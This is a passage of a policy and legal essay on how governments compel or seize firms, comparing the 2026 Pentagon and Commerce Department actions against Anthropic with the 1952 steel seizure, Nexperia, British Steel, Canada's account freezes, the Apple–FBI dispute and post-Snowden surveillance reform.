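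The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark in April about novel and difficult questions. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years is little evidence for a forecast, and full courts rarely rehear cases. The petition was still pending then, and granting it would not by itself lift the designation.

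In California, the government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then had the appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment replaced the March injunction with a permanent one, which the government would have to appeal separately. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case as of mid-October, but the government still had until at least late October to appeal. The Washington case had not settled by November 18, when the government was still fighting the rehearing.

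For contractors, the Section 4713 designation matters most. National Law Review advises them to treat it as an active requirement, look for indirect uses of Claude in their work, and be careful about what they certify to the Pentagon. A large contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether than to prove that none of its output reached a military project, so Hegseth could still get part of the boycott that his lawyers conceded he had no authority to order.

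## Taking control of a firm under emergency powers

Anthropic lost customers because of the Pentagon's designation, but its managers stayed in charge. When a government compels a firm to help, the managers still choose how to carry out the order and what else the firm does. If the government takes control of the firm, officials or their appointees make those choices. The state may give the managers binding directions, replace them, exercise the owners' votes or take ownership.

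A takeover would remove most of an AI developer's legal defenses, because whoever runs the company has to choose to raise them. Its existing managers could argue that its weights aren't a "material" under the Defense Production Act, or that an order to retrain a model compels speech. A state-appointed manager could instead tell the engineers to copy the weights.

### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, hours before steelworkers were due to strike. Little changed at the plants. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf, and the workers stayed on.

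The companies went to court at once. The next day a judge refused to order an emergency halt to the seizure. On April 29 another judge, David Pine, found the seizure unlawful, but an appeals court stayed his order a day later, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court then took the case without waiting for the appeals court to rule. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, it ruled for the companies, six to three. The government returned the mills 55 days after seizing them, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

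Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to order the seizure must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized it, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The president's role as commander in chief didn't let him take private property within the United States to keep production going.

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

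1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has to show that the whole federal government lacks the power.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events more than on abstract theory.
3. If Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

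Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed statutes setting conditions for seizures and Truman hadn't followed them. But judges have to choose the category, and their choice can decide the case. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential order suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. A president who took over an AI developer would look for the same kind of tacit approval.

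### If Congress has authorized it

*Youngstown* offers firms little protection once a statute authorizes the seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948, the draft law, still lets the president order "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces' use. If a firm refuses, he can take immediate possession of its plant and run it, with compensation. The government admitted in *Youngstown* (1952) that it hadn't met this law's conditions.

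The law fits a steel mill better than an AI developer. A hosted chatbot is a service, and a general-purpose model isn't exclusively for the armed forces. A version built for military customers and delivered as a file comes closer to fitting. The hypothetical agency with a backlog of smugglers' messages could benefit from the law only if it were part of the military. I think a developer would have a good argument against applying the law to it, but the text is old and judges have rarely interpreted it.

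When the government takes over a firm, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. If the government runs a business temporarily and then returns it, it must pay the owner something like rent. After the government took over coal mines in 1943 to stop a strike, the Supreme Court required it to compensate one owner for operating losses it had caused. The Court has also held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the requirement probably covers model weights.

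The government normally compensates the owner after the taking. If the owner can sue for payment, a judge will usually decline to stop an authorized taking. When officials act without authority, the owner may have no claim on the Treasury but can ask for an injunction. The steel companies were in this second situation, and Justice Black cited doubt about whether they could ever collect.

### Nexperia

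Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing supplies in an emergency, reportedly for the first time. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. For a year, the minister could block or reverse company decisions about assets, technology and staff, but normal production could continue.

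The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, went further than the minister. On October 1, at the request of Nexperia's European executives, it suspended Zhang. Within a week it had also appointed a director with a deciding vote and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

Neither the minister nor the court could control the factories in China. *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen that October and have since been arranging supplies from domestic wafer makers. Beijing also blocked exports from the factories, and European carmakers began running short of chips. On November 19, after talks with China, Karremans suspended his order. It had lasted 50 days, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

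The court's measures outlasted the order. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes further restrictions that the Enterprise Chamber imposed in November 2026. Wingtech must withdraw some of its claims in China or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a court has frozen Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. The court-appointed officials were supposed to be temporary, but they may arrange a permanent change of owner. They are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls their plans expropriation.

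### British Steel

Britain had no suitable existing law, so Parliament passed a new one. The Chinese group Jingye, which had bought British Steel in 2020 for £70 million, was considering closing the country's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening. The Act let ministers direct the company's operations and secure its raw materials while Jingye remained the legal owner, and made it a crime to disobey a direction.

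This arrangement lasted 15 months. According to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*, the government had provided £484 million in working capital by May 2026. Parliament then passed a second law, and on July 16, 2026, the state became the owner.

Jingye may get no compensation for British Steel. NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026) quotes the business secretary, Peter Kyle, saying that an independent assessor will decide whether any is due. Paying nothing would not necessarily be unfair, since Jingye itself said the works were losing £700,000 a day, and few buyers would pay much for such a business. ChinaTechNews' *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026) reports that Jingye has opened negotiations under investment treaties and reserved the right to go to international arbitration.

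British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They could have reviewed a particular direction to the company, but the public dispute has been about money. In Jackson's terms, Parliament took only hours to give ministers the fullest authorization a legislature can give.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022 Canada used emergency powers to compel banks to help the government, but left their managers in charge. Truckers and others protesting COVID-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On February 14 the government invoked the Emergencies Act, passed in 1988, for the first time. An order under the Act required banks to find the accounts of people involved in the blockades, freeze them without a court order, and report to the police. It also protected banks that complied in good faith from lawsuits. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The government revoked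 the emergency on February 23.

A public inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the Emergencies Act's very high standard, but the courts disagreed. On January 23, 2024, Judge Richard Mosley held that there had been no national emergency and that the measures violated the rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision on January 16, 2026. Its judges thought the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026).

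The government argues that the judges used hindsight and decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, when they should have asked whether ministers acted reasonably on what they knew in February 2022. This is a serious objection, though the Court of Appeal said it had relied on the record before the government at the time. Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups.

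### An export order that switched off a model

In June 2026 Anthropic shut down its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a government order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order didn't require a general shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

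According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a license. The letter cited as its legal basis Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on interim controls for emerging technologies, and Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

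Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. A pending bill would give it power over remote access, which suggests its existing power is doubtful. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a license requirement covering every foreign person worldwide unprecedented.

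The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but four House members, two from each party, also asked Commerce whether the capability was unique to these models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

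Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and a customer, filed the lawsuit against the order on June 23. Such suits are difficult because Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days and before any judge had ruled on the order.

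The US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company fell short of these commitments. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

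An export ban is regulation, but Commerce lifted this one in exchange for work and access that the government wanted. The work may well be sensible, and Anthropic described it as a possible template for the industry. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the risk of officials turning off its models at will would hang over that sale.

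### How fast states and courts moved

| Measure | Began | Lasted | First ruling on its legality | What the ruling changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | 55 days | Day 21; final on day 55 | The owners got the mills back |
| Canadian account freezes | February 14, 2022 | 9 days | Day 708 | Nothing for the accounts, which banks had long since released |
| Control of British Steel | April 12, 2025 | 15 months, then state ownership | None reported | – |
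| Dutch minister's Nexperia order | September 30, 2025 | 50 days | None before he suspended it | – |
| Fable 5 export order | June 12, 2026 | 18 days | None before Commerce withdrew it | – |

In all four recent cases the government ended or replaced its measure before a court ruled on whether it was lawful. Foreign pressure and negotiation counted for more than the courts. The courts may still have influenced these decisions, because officials who expect to lose have a reason to stop early, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens. The best evidence that late rulings matter is the Canadian government's own submission, in which it complains that the rulings will make the Act hard to use in the next crisis.

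The steel case shows that courts can also move quickly. The owners had money and sued the same night, the seizure was public, and the main dispute was about law, so nobody needed months to gather evidence. Judge Lin blocked most of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But a fast court does not necessarily limit the state. In the Nexperia case, the Amsterdam court acted within a day of the minister and took control away from the owner.

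### What there is to take in an AI developer

Britain could keep Scunthorpe running because the furnaces, the ore and the workers were all in one place. Very little of an AI developer's value is in its offices. Its model weights are stored on servers that often belong to a cloud company, sometimes in several countries. An official could gain control of the weights through the cloud company, or by taking over the developer's board and giving orders to its staff, as the Dutch court's appointees could in Nijmegen.

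When the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, it gained control of only part of the company because some of the factories were in China. Model weights are different from factories, because one copy is enough to use the whole model. But taking one copy wouldn't stop a foreign subsidiary or cloud provider that held another from running it. A state could therefore gain use of a model fairly easily, but exclusive control would be much harder.

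Suppose the hypothetical developer rents its 50,000 chips from a cloud company at $2 an hour each. A state that took over the developer would owe $2.4 million a day, and customers whose payments help cover that bill might leave if they disliked the new management. The National Audit Office found that the Scunthorpe steelworks cost Britain about £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026). The cloud company's contract might also let it withdraw if the developer changes hands. In the United States, officials could respond by issuing a rated order or an allocation order to the cloud company.

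Staff are the hardest asset to keep in a takeover. Truman's seizure postponed a strike without forcing anyone to work, and British Steel's unions welcomed a rescue that saved their members' jobs. AI researchers with offers from rivals would have less reason to stay, and outside a military draft the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude prevents the government from forcing them to. A few competent operators could keep an existing model running, but training its successor would need many more of the people who had left. A takeover is therefore most useful when the state wants the existing model for a specific task.

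The agency with the smuggling backlog is in this position, since its analysts need the model for a week. If officials took over the developer and the courts moved as fast as they did in 1952, the final ruling would come nearly seven weeks after the analysts had finished with the model. The owners would get their company back, but the agency would keep its analysis and perhaps a copy of the weights.

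A developer's best chance would be an emergency court order halting the takeover in the first day or two, which the steel companies asked for and didn't get. Its argument would be stronger than theirs, because their mills came back intact, whereas money can't restore the secrecy of a file once other people have it. The government would answer that its classified systems are secure and that any loss to the developer can be measured in dollars.

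Having to pay compensation might deter a state from taking the whole company. Bove gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year. A copy of the weights would cost the state far less, because the developer would keep the original and its customers, and a court might award little more than a license fee. Compensation therefore protects a developer least against the copying of its weights, which is the hardest kind of taking to reverse.

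## What publicity, employees and rival firms change

Foreign pressure did more than judges to end several recent emergency measures. This is one form of public contest, meaning pressure that people outside a courtroom put on a government or on the firm it wants to compel. People can react to a demand only once it is disclosed. Voters then take sides, employees protest or quit, and customers and investors stay or leave. Rival firms can support a firm that refuses or take its business, and legislators can change the law.

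Apple in 2016 and Anthropic in 2026 both fought the government publicly, and both had a good deal of support in the polls. Apple's rivals and Anthropic's rivals reacted in opposite ways, which probably mattered more.

### What the pollsters asked

In 2016 poll results depended heavily on the question. Pew Research Center (2016) gave respondents the FBI's argument that the phone was important to its investigation and Apple's argument that unlocking it could endanger other users' information, then asked whether Apple should "unlock the iPhone". A majority said yes. Reuters and Ipsos polled people online at almost the same time but gave them only Apple's argument, and more people backed the company. iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* criticizes both pollsters, Pew partly because it began by mentioning "terrorist attacks".

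KPBS's *Poll* (2016) adds that Pew's word "unlock" didn't match the court order, which told Apple to help the FBI get around the limit on wrong passcode guesses. A Pew researcher defended it as the clearest way to ask. In March, NBC News and the Wall Street Journal came closer to the order by asking about building software to bypass the phone's security features (GigaLaw, *Americans Split on Whether Apple Should Help FBI Unlock iPhone*, 2016). Apple led by five points, which *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America* (Chew, 2016) treats as a tie given the margin of error. But in a March poll by CBS News and the New York Times, 50 percent wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 45 percent didn't (CBS News, *Apple isn't backing down on iPhone privacy battle*).

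Two polls in 2026 asked directly about the dispute with Anthropic. Morning Consult conducted one for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The other is Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Firm's side | Government's side |
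|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2016 | 1,002 adults | Should Apple unlock the iPhone? | 38% | 51% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, February 2016 | Online respondents | Do you agree with Apple's decision to oppose the order? | 46% | 35% |
| NBC/Wall Street Journal, March 2016 | 1,200 voters | Should Apple cooperate by building the software? | 47% | 42% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
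| ITIF, February 2026 | The same adults | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 45% | 35% |
| Change Research, March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |

The wording of the 2026 questions seems to favor the company. Morning Consult gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a firm might ban, and few people like the sound of either. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were there to prevent misuse. Asking whether a private firm should be able to veto a lawful military order might have produced quite different results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March, asked about military AI without mentioning any company. Respondents opposed AI target selection by 51 to 36 percent but divided almost evenly on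 surveillance "for security purposes", with 45 percent in favor and 44 percent opposed.

Partisanship is a larger difference between the two disputes. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that 56 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats wanted Apple to unlock the phone. Ten years later, Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 to 4 percent, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Most Republicans also supported using emergency laws to force compliance. A president can ignore a hostile national poll more easily when his own voters agree with him.

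People had also heard less about the Anthropic dispute than about the Apple one. In 2016, 39 percent told Pew they had heard a lot about the order to Apple. Only 12 percent told Morning Consult the same about Anthropic's dispute, though it asked them two days before Trump and Hegseth acted.

### Who filed in court

Fifteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, signed one brief supporting Apple, and 17 others, including Airbnb, eBay and Twitter, signed another (Apple, 2016). AT&T and Intel each wrote their own. A summary posted by Stanford Law School describes this as a rare display of unity from Apple's "sometime-rivals". *Who's for Apple and Who's for the FBI* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) lists police and prosecutors' associations, the county's district attorney and relatives of some of the victims as supporters of the FBI. The husband of another victim wrote in support of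 Apple. The FBI got into the phone before the judge could hear the case, so none of these arguments were tested in court.

Judge Lin relied partly on two outside filings in Anthropic's case when she found, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the Pentagon's measures would frighten others out of speaking. In one, thirty-eight employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures would chill professional debate about AI's risks. In the other, trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts and members who feared the same treatment "without findings or process" of their own.

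In Washington, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon also had outside support, including from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

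### Employees

Employee protest has helped end a company's work on a Pentagon project before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to keep refusing what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. They objected to domestic mass surveillance and to "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), soon had over 450, almost 400 of them from Google (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*), and had nearly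 900 by March 10 (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff separately wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean (The Decoder). Workers at Amazon and Microsoft wrote similar letters (HRD, *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute.

All four companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. A May report by Fortune (2026) offers one explanation for Google's decision. The company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests, which made it harder for staff to organize. The main protest against its new deal was a letter with about a thousand signatures, while Google's parent company employs more than 180,000 people.

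Giving in to staff had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up one small contract. After March 2026, its executives knew that a firm could lose access to the whole defense market for refusing to allow two uses of its technology. Staff protest probably works best before the government has punished another firm for refusing.

### Rival firms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of February 27, hours after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired, and published details the next day. It listed three "red lines" that bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports OpenAI's claim that its agreement had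 more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and objected to the designation of Anthropic.

The contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the language Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also relies on technical limits. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates safety software around them that it can update. It says it isn't supplying models without safety training.

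The Pentagon therefore let OpenAI have a kind of live control that Anthropic never had, while warning that Anthropic might interfere with a model Anthropic couldn't reach. The department could answer that OpenAI had accepted the principle it cared about, which was that the law, not the supplier, sets the limits. In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't check whether he was right because OpenAI published only parts of the contract.

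Publicity changed that contract. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) shows a protest display against the deal outside the Capitol on March 6. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The revision took days, far less than any court needed, but it left the "all lawful purposes" clause in place.

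Google, Microsoft and Amazon had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks by early May. Google's agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose and gives the company no veto over lawful operations. Microsoft made its agreement soon after filing a brief in March that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon's punishment.

In 2016 the same companies had supported Apple, and commercial interest explains much of the difference. Only Apple could sign software for Farook's phone, so no rival could win business by being more helpful, and each could imagine receiving the next order. In 2026 several firms could sell the Pentagon what it wanted.

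### What a ready substitute does

Suppose the agency with the smuggling backlog asks a developer to drop its surveillance clause, and the developer refuses. The agency then uses a rival's model, which has no such clause and takes nine days to clear the backlog instead of seven. The refusal delays the agency by two days, and the analysts still get profiles of everyone named in the messages.

The agency now has little reason to seek an order under the Defense Production Act, and its lawyers would struggle to explain why national defense depended on this particular firm. In that sense competition protects a developer from compulsion, and Hegseth weakened his own threat to use the Act when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But competition also makes it easier to punish a developer, because an agency that can replace a model in nine days loses almost nothing by blacklisting the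 firm that makes it.

If the rival needed a year, the refusal would stop the agency, giving it both a motive to compel the developer and a better legal argument for doing so.

When substitutes are available, a developer that refuses avoids taking part but may lose a great deal of money, and the people it wanted to protect gain very little. This is a serious objection to relying on corporate refusal, but not a complete one, since OpenAI's published limits resemble the two that Anthropic defended, and OpenAI might have asked for less if Anthropic had given in quietly. The firms could achieve more by refusing together, as the open letter urged. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on a boycott, so each would have to decide on its own to refuse and trust the others to do the same.

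In the Apple case, once a hacking firm from outside the industry could open the phone, the FBI no longer needed Apple's help, regardless of how many other companies had filed briefs supporting Apple.

### Customers and investors

Consumers, who risk nothing by taking the company's side, seem to have rewarded Anthropic. Claude reached first place among free apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to the news digest Briefly. Business customers were more cautious, since a contractor that sides with Anthropic may risk losing its largest customer. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients if all the measures stood.

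Investors were less easily frightened. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq at $83 on November 19, 2026, and they closed that day at $97.17. A CNBC presenter put the company's value at almost $2 trillion, about twice its valuation when investors bought in May. The next morning Emil Michael told the channel that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, and the shares traded at around $87 before the market opened, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a political news site. The drop is hard to attribute to Michael's remark, since the price had been falling since the first day's peak. Still, a stock market listing gives officials a new way to put pressure on a company, because shareholders can react to an interview within minutes.

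### Legislators

Publicity produced bills in both disputes but no law. In 2016 lawmakers were considering one bill that might require back doors in encryption and another to set up a commission on the subject, Geller reported in *More Americans support Apple than FBI in iPhone battle, poll shows*. Both failed. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to keep the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human authorization. Representative Liccardo proposed his amendment against retaliation the same month. Neither had become law by the start of December. Democrats take over both chambers in January, which improves the prospects of such bills, but the president can veto them.

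### What changed after 2013

Both disputes were public from the start, whereas the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed in 2013 had run for years before the public saw any of the orders behind them. On June 5 the Guardian published a FISC order that made Verizon hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The next day, reports on Prism described how the NSA collected messages from internet companies under Section 702.

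The FISC had approved bulk collection of phone records since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The phone companies could not disclose the orders. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so.

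The companies hadn't gone to court either. Judge Claire Eagan of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged a bulk order for phone records.

Publication let people show that the surveillance affected them, which they had to do to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a lawsuit against Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was collecting their messages. Once the Verizon order was public, the ACLU could show that it was affected because it was a Verizon customer. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the phone records program. By then an independent oversight board had reported that it could find no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference.

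Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. The act left call records with the phone companies, required the government to ask the FISC for records connected to a specific person, account or device, and changed the rules on national security letters. It also let the court hear from outside lawyers and required the government to review important rulings for release. Companies had meanwhile strengthened their encryption, partly because of the disclosures, according to Geller. The stronger encryption led to the FBI's problem with Farook's phone.

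Congress renewed Section 702 largely intact in 2018 and 2024, without requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. Public alarm had also faded. In July 2013, 56 percent of respondents to the NBC/Wall Street Journal poll worried more that the government would go too far and violate privacy, while 36 percent wanted it to go further against terrorists. By March 2016, the figures were 44 and 47 percent.

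### Is publicity the strongest limit?

The phone records program is the best evidence that publicity can check the state where secret oversight does not. Judges approved the program in secret for seven years and legislators received secret briefings, but it kept running until two years after a newspaper published one of the orders. British ministers also narrowed their demand on Apple after the press revealed it and Washington objected, while the court was still hearing arguments over secrecy. OpenAI changed its contract within days of the criticism.

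But publicity has also led legislators to approve the practices it exposed. Within three years of learning about the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping, Congress had authorized much of it and given the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, a protection that would have been no use to a company that had refused.

Publicity can also provoke the state. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic mainly because it had criticized them in public. The most widely reported dispute of 2026 ended with a designation still in force and four large competitors under contract. But officials announced the punishment on social media, and their posts gave Lin much of her evidence of retaliation, which made it easier to challenge than a quiet exclusion would have been.

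Publicity was only one cause of the 2015 reform. Section 215 was also about to expire, an appeals court had just ruled against the government, and the oversight board had found little benefit from its use. Section 702 had expiry dates too, but its opponents lacked the other advantages, because officials could point to real intelligence from it and its official targets were foreigners. On this evidence, a public scandal would probably help the customer in Houston more than the freight broker in Mombasa.

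Publicity seems most powerful when it triggers the other limits, by giving plaintiffs a case and legislators a reason to vote. Those limits can sometimes take effect without it. For example, an audit ordered by Congress uncovered the FBI's exigent letters without any leak.

### The cases nobody sees

All these comparisons rest on demands that became public. Suppose officials make 100 demands of AI developers. Ten become public, and in eight of those the firm gets the demand dropped or narrowed. In the other 90, the firm complies under a gag order. A historian working from newspapers would conclude that firms get 80% of demands dropped or narrowed, when the true figure is 8%.

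The error could be in the opposite direction if the 90 were routine requests that no sensible firm would fight. Firms also choose which disputes to publicize, and presumably prefer those they expect to win. So even a perfect record in public disputes would be weak evidence of how often a firm could resist in secret.

The same caution applies to the absence of any known fight between an intelligence agency and a developer over model weights. The agencies may never have asked, or a developer may have agreed, with or without an order, and been unable or unwilling to talk about it. A partial leak can mislead too. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of millions of Americans and that one phone company, Qwest, had refused to take part. No company challenged the secret court orders that began that year, but outsiders could not learn this until 2013. Until then,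 a reader could reasonably have concluded from the Qwest story that phone companies were willing to resist.

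## Would the limits hold for a developer of AGI?

The known disputes were about messages, phone records, one iPhone and a model that rivals could replace. AGI would be much more valuable, and officials could use any of these powers to try to obtain it.

| Power | Who authorizes it? | What standard? | Who can challenge it? | Review before compliance? | Does the public learn? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
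| Section 702 directive (law lapsed, old directives continue) | Attorney general and intelligence director | Foreign targets; court-approved procedures | The provider | Yes, if it refuses and waits | Rarely, years later | Contempt, after a court order |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevant to a terrorism or spying inquiry | The recipient | Yes, if it objects | Mostly yearly totals | Contempt; prison for some gag breaches |
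| Rated order | The Pentagon and some other agencies | National defense | The firm | Only by emergency court order | Seldom | Up to a year in prison |
| Allocation order | Commerce or the president | National defense; by regulation, a shortage | The firm | Only by emergency court order | Probably | Up to a year in prison |
| All Writs Act order | A judge | Necessary; agreeable to legal usage | The company | Yes, if it objects in time | Sometimes | Contempt |
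| British capability notice | Minister and judicial commissioner | Necessary and proportionate | Company, campaign groups | Partly | By leak or ruling | Injunction, then contempt |
| Australian capability notice | Two ministers | Reasonable, proportionate, feasible | The company | Partly | Yearly count | Large fine |
| Supply chain designation | Defense secretary | Risk to government systems | The supplier | No | Yes, in 2026 | The designation is the penalty |
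| Export license letter | Commerce | Risky foreign users | Company or customers, with difficulty | No | Yes, in 2026 | Fines, prison |
| Emergency takeover | President, minister or parliament | Varies by statute | The owners | Only by emergency court order | Yes | Loss of control |

A firm can insist on a court ruling before it complies with a Section 702 directive or a national security letter, but those powers mainly give the state access to customers' messages and records. Under most of the powers that could give the state the model itself, the firm must comply first and sue afterwards. The main exception is the All Writs Act, the vaguest of these laws. A developer therefore has better protection for its customers' data than for its own technology.

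### The reassuring argument

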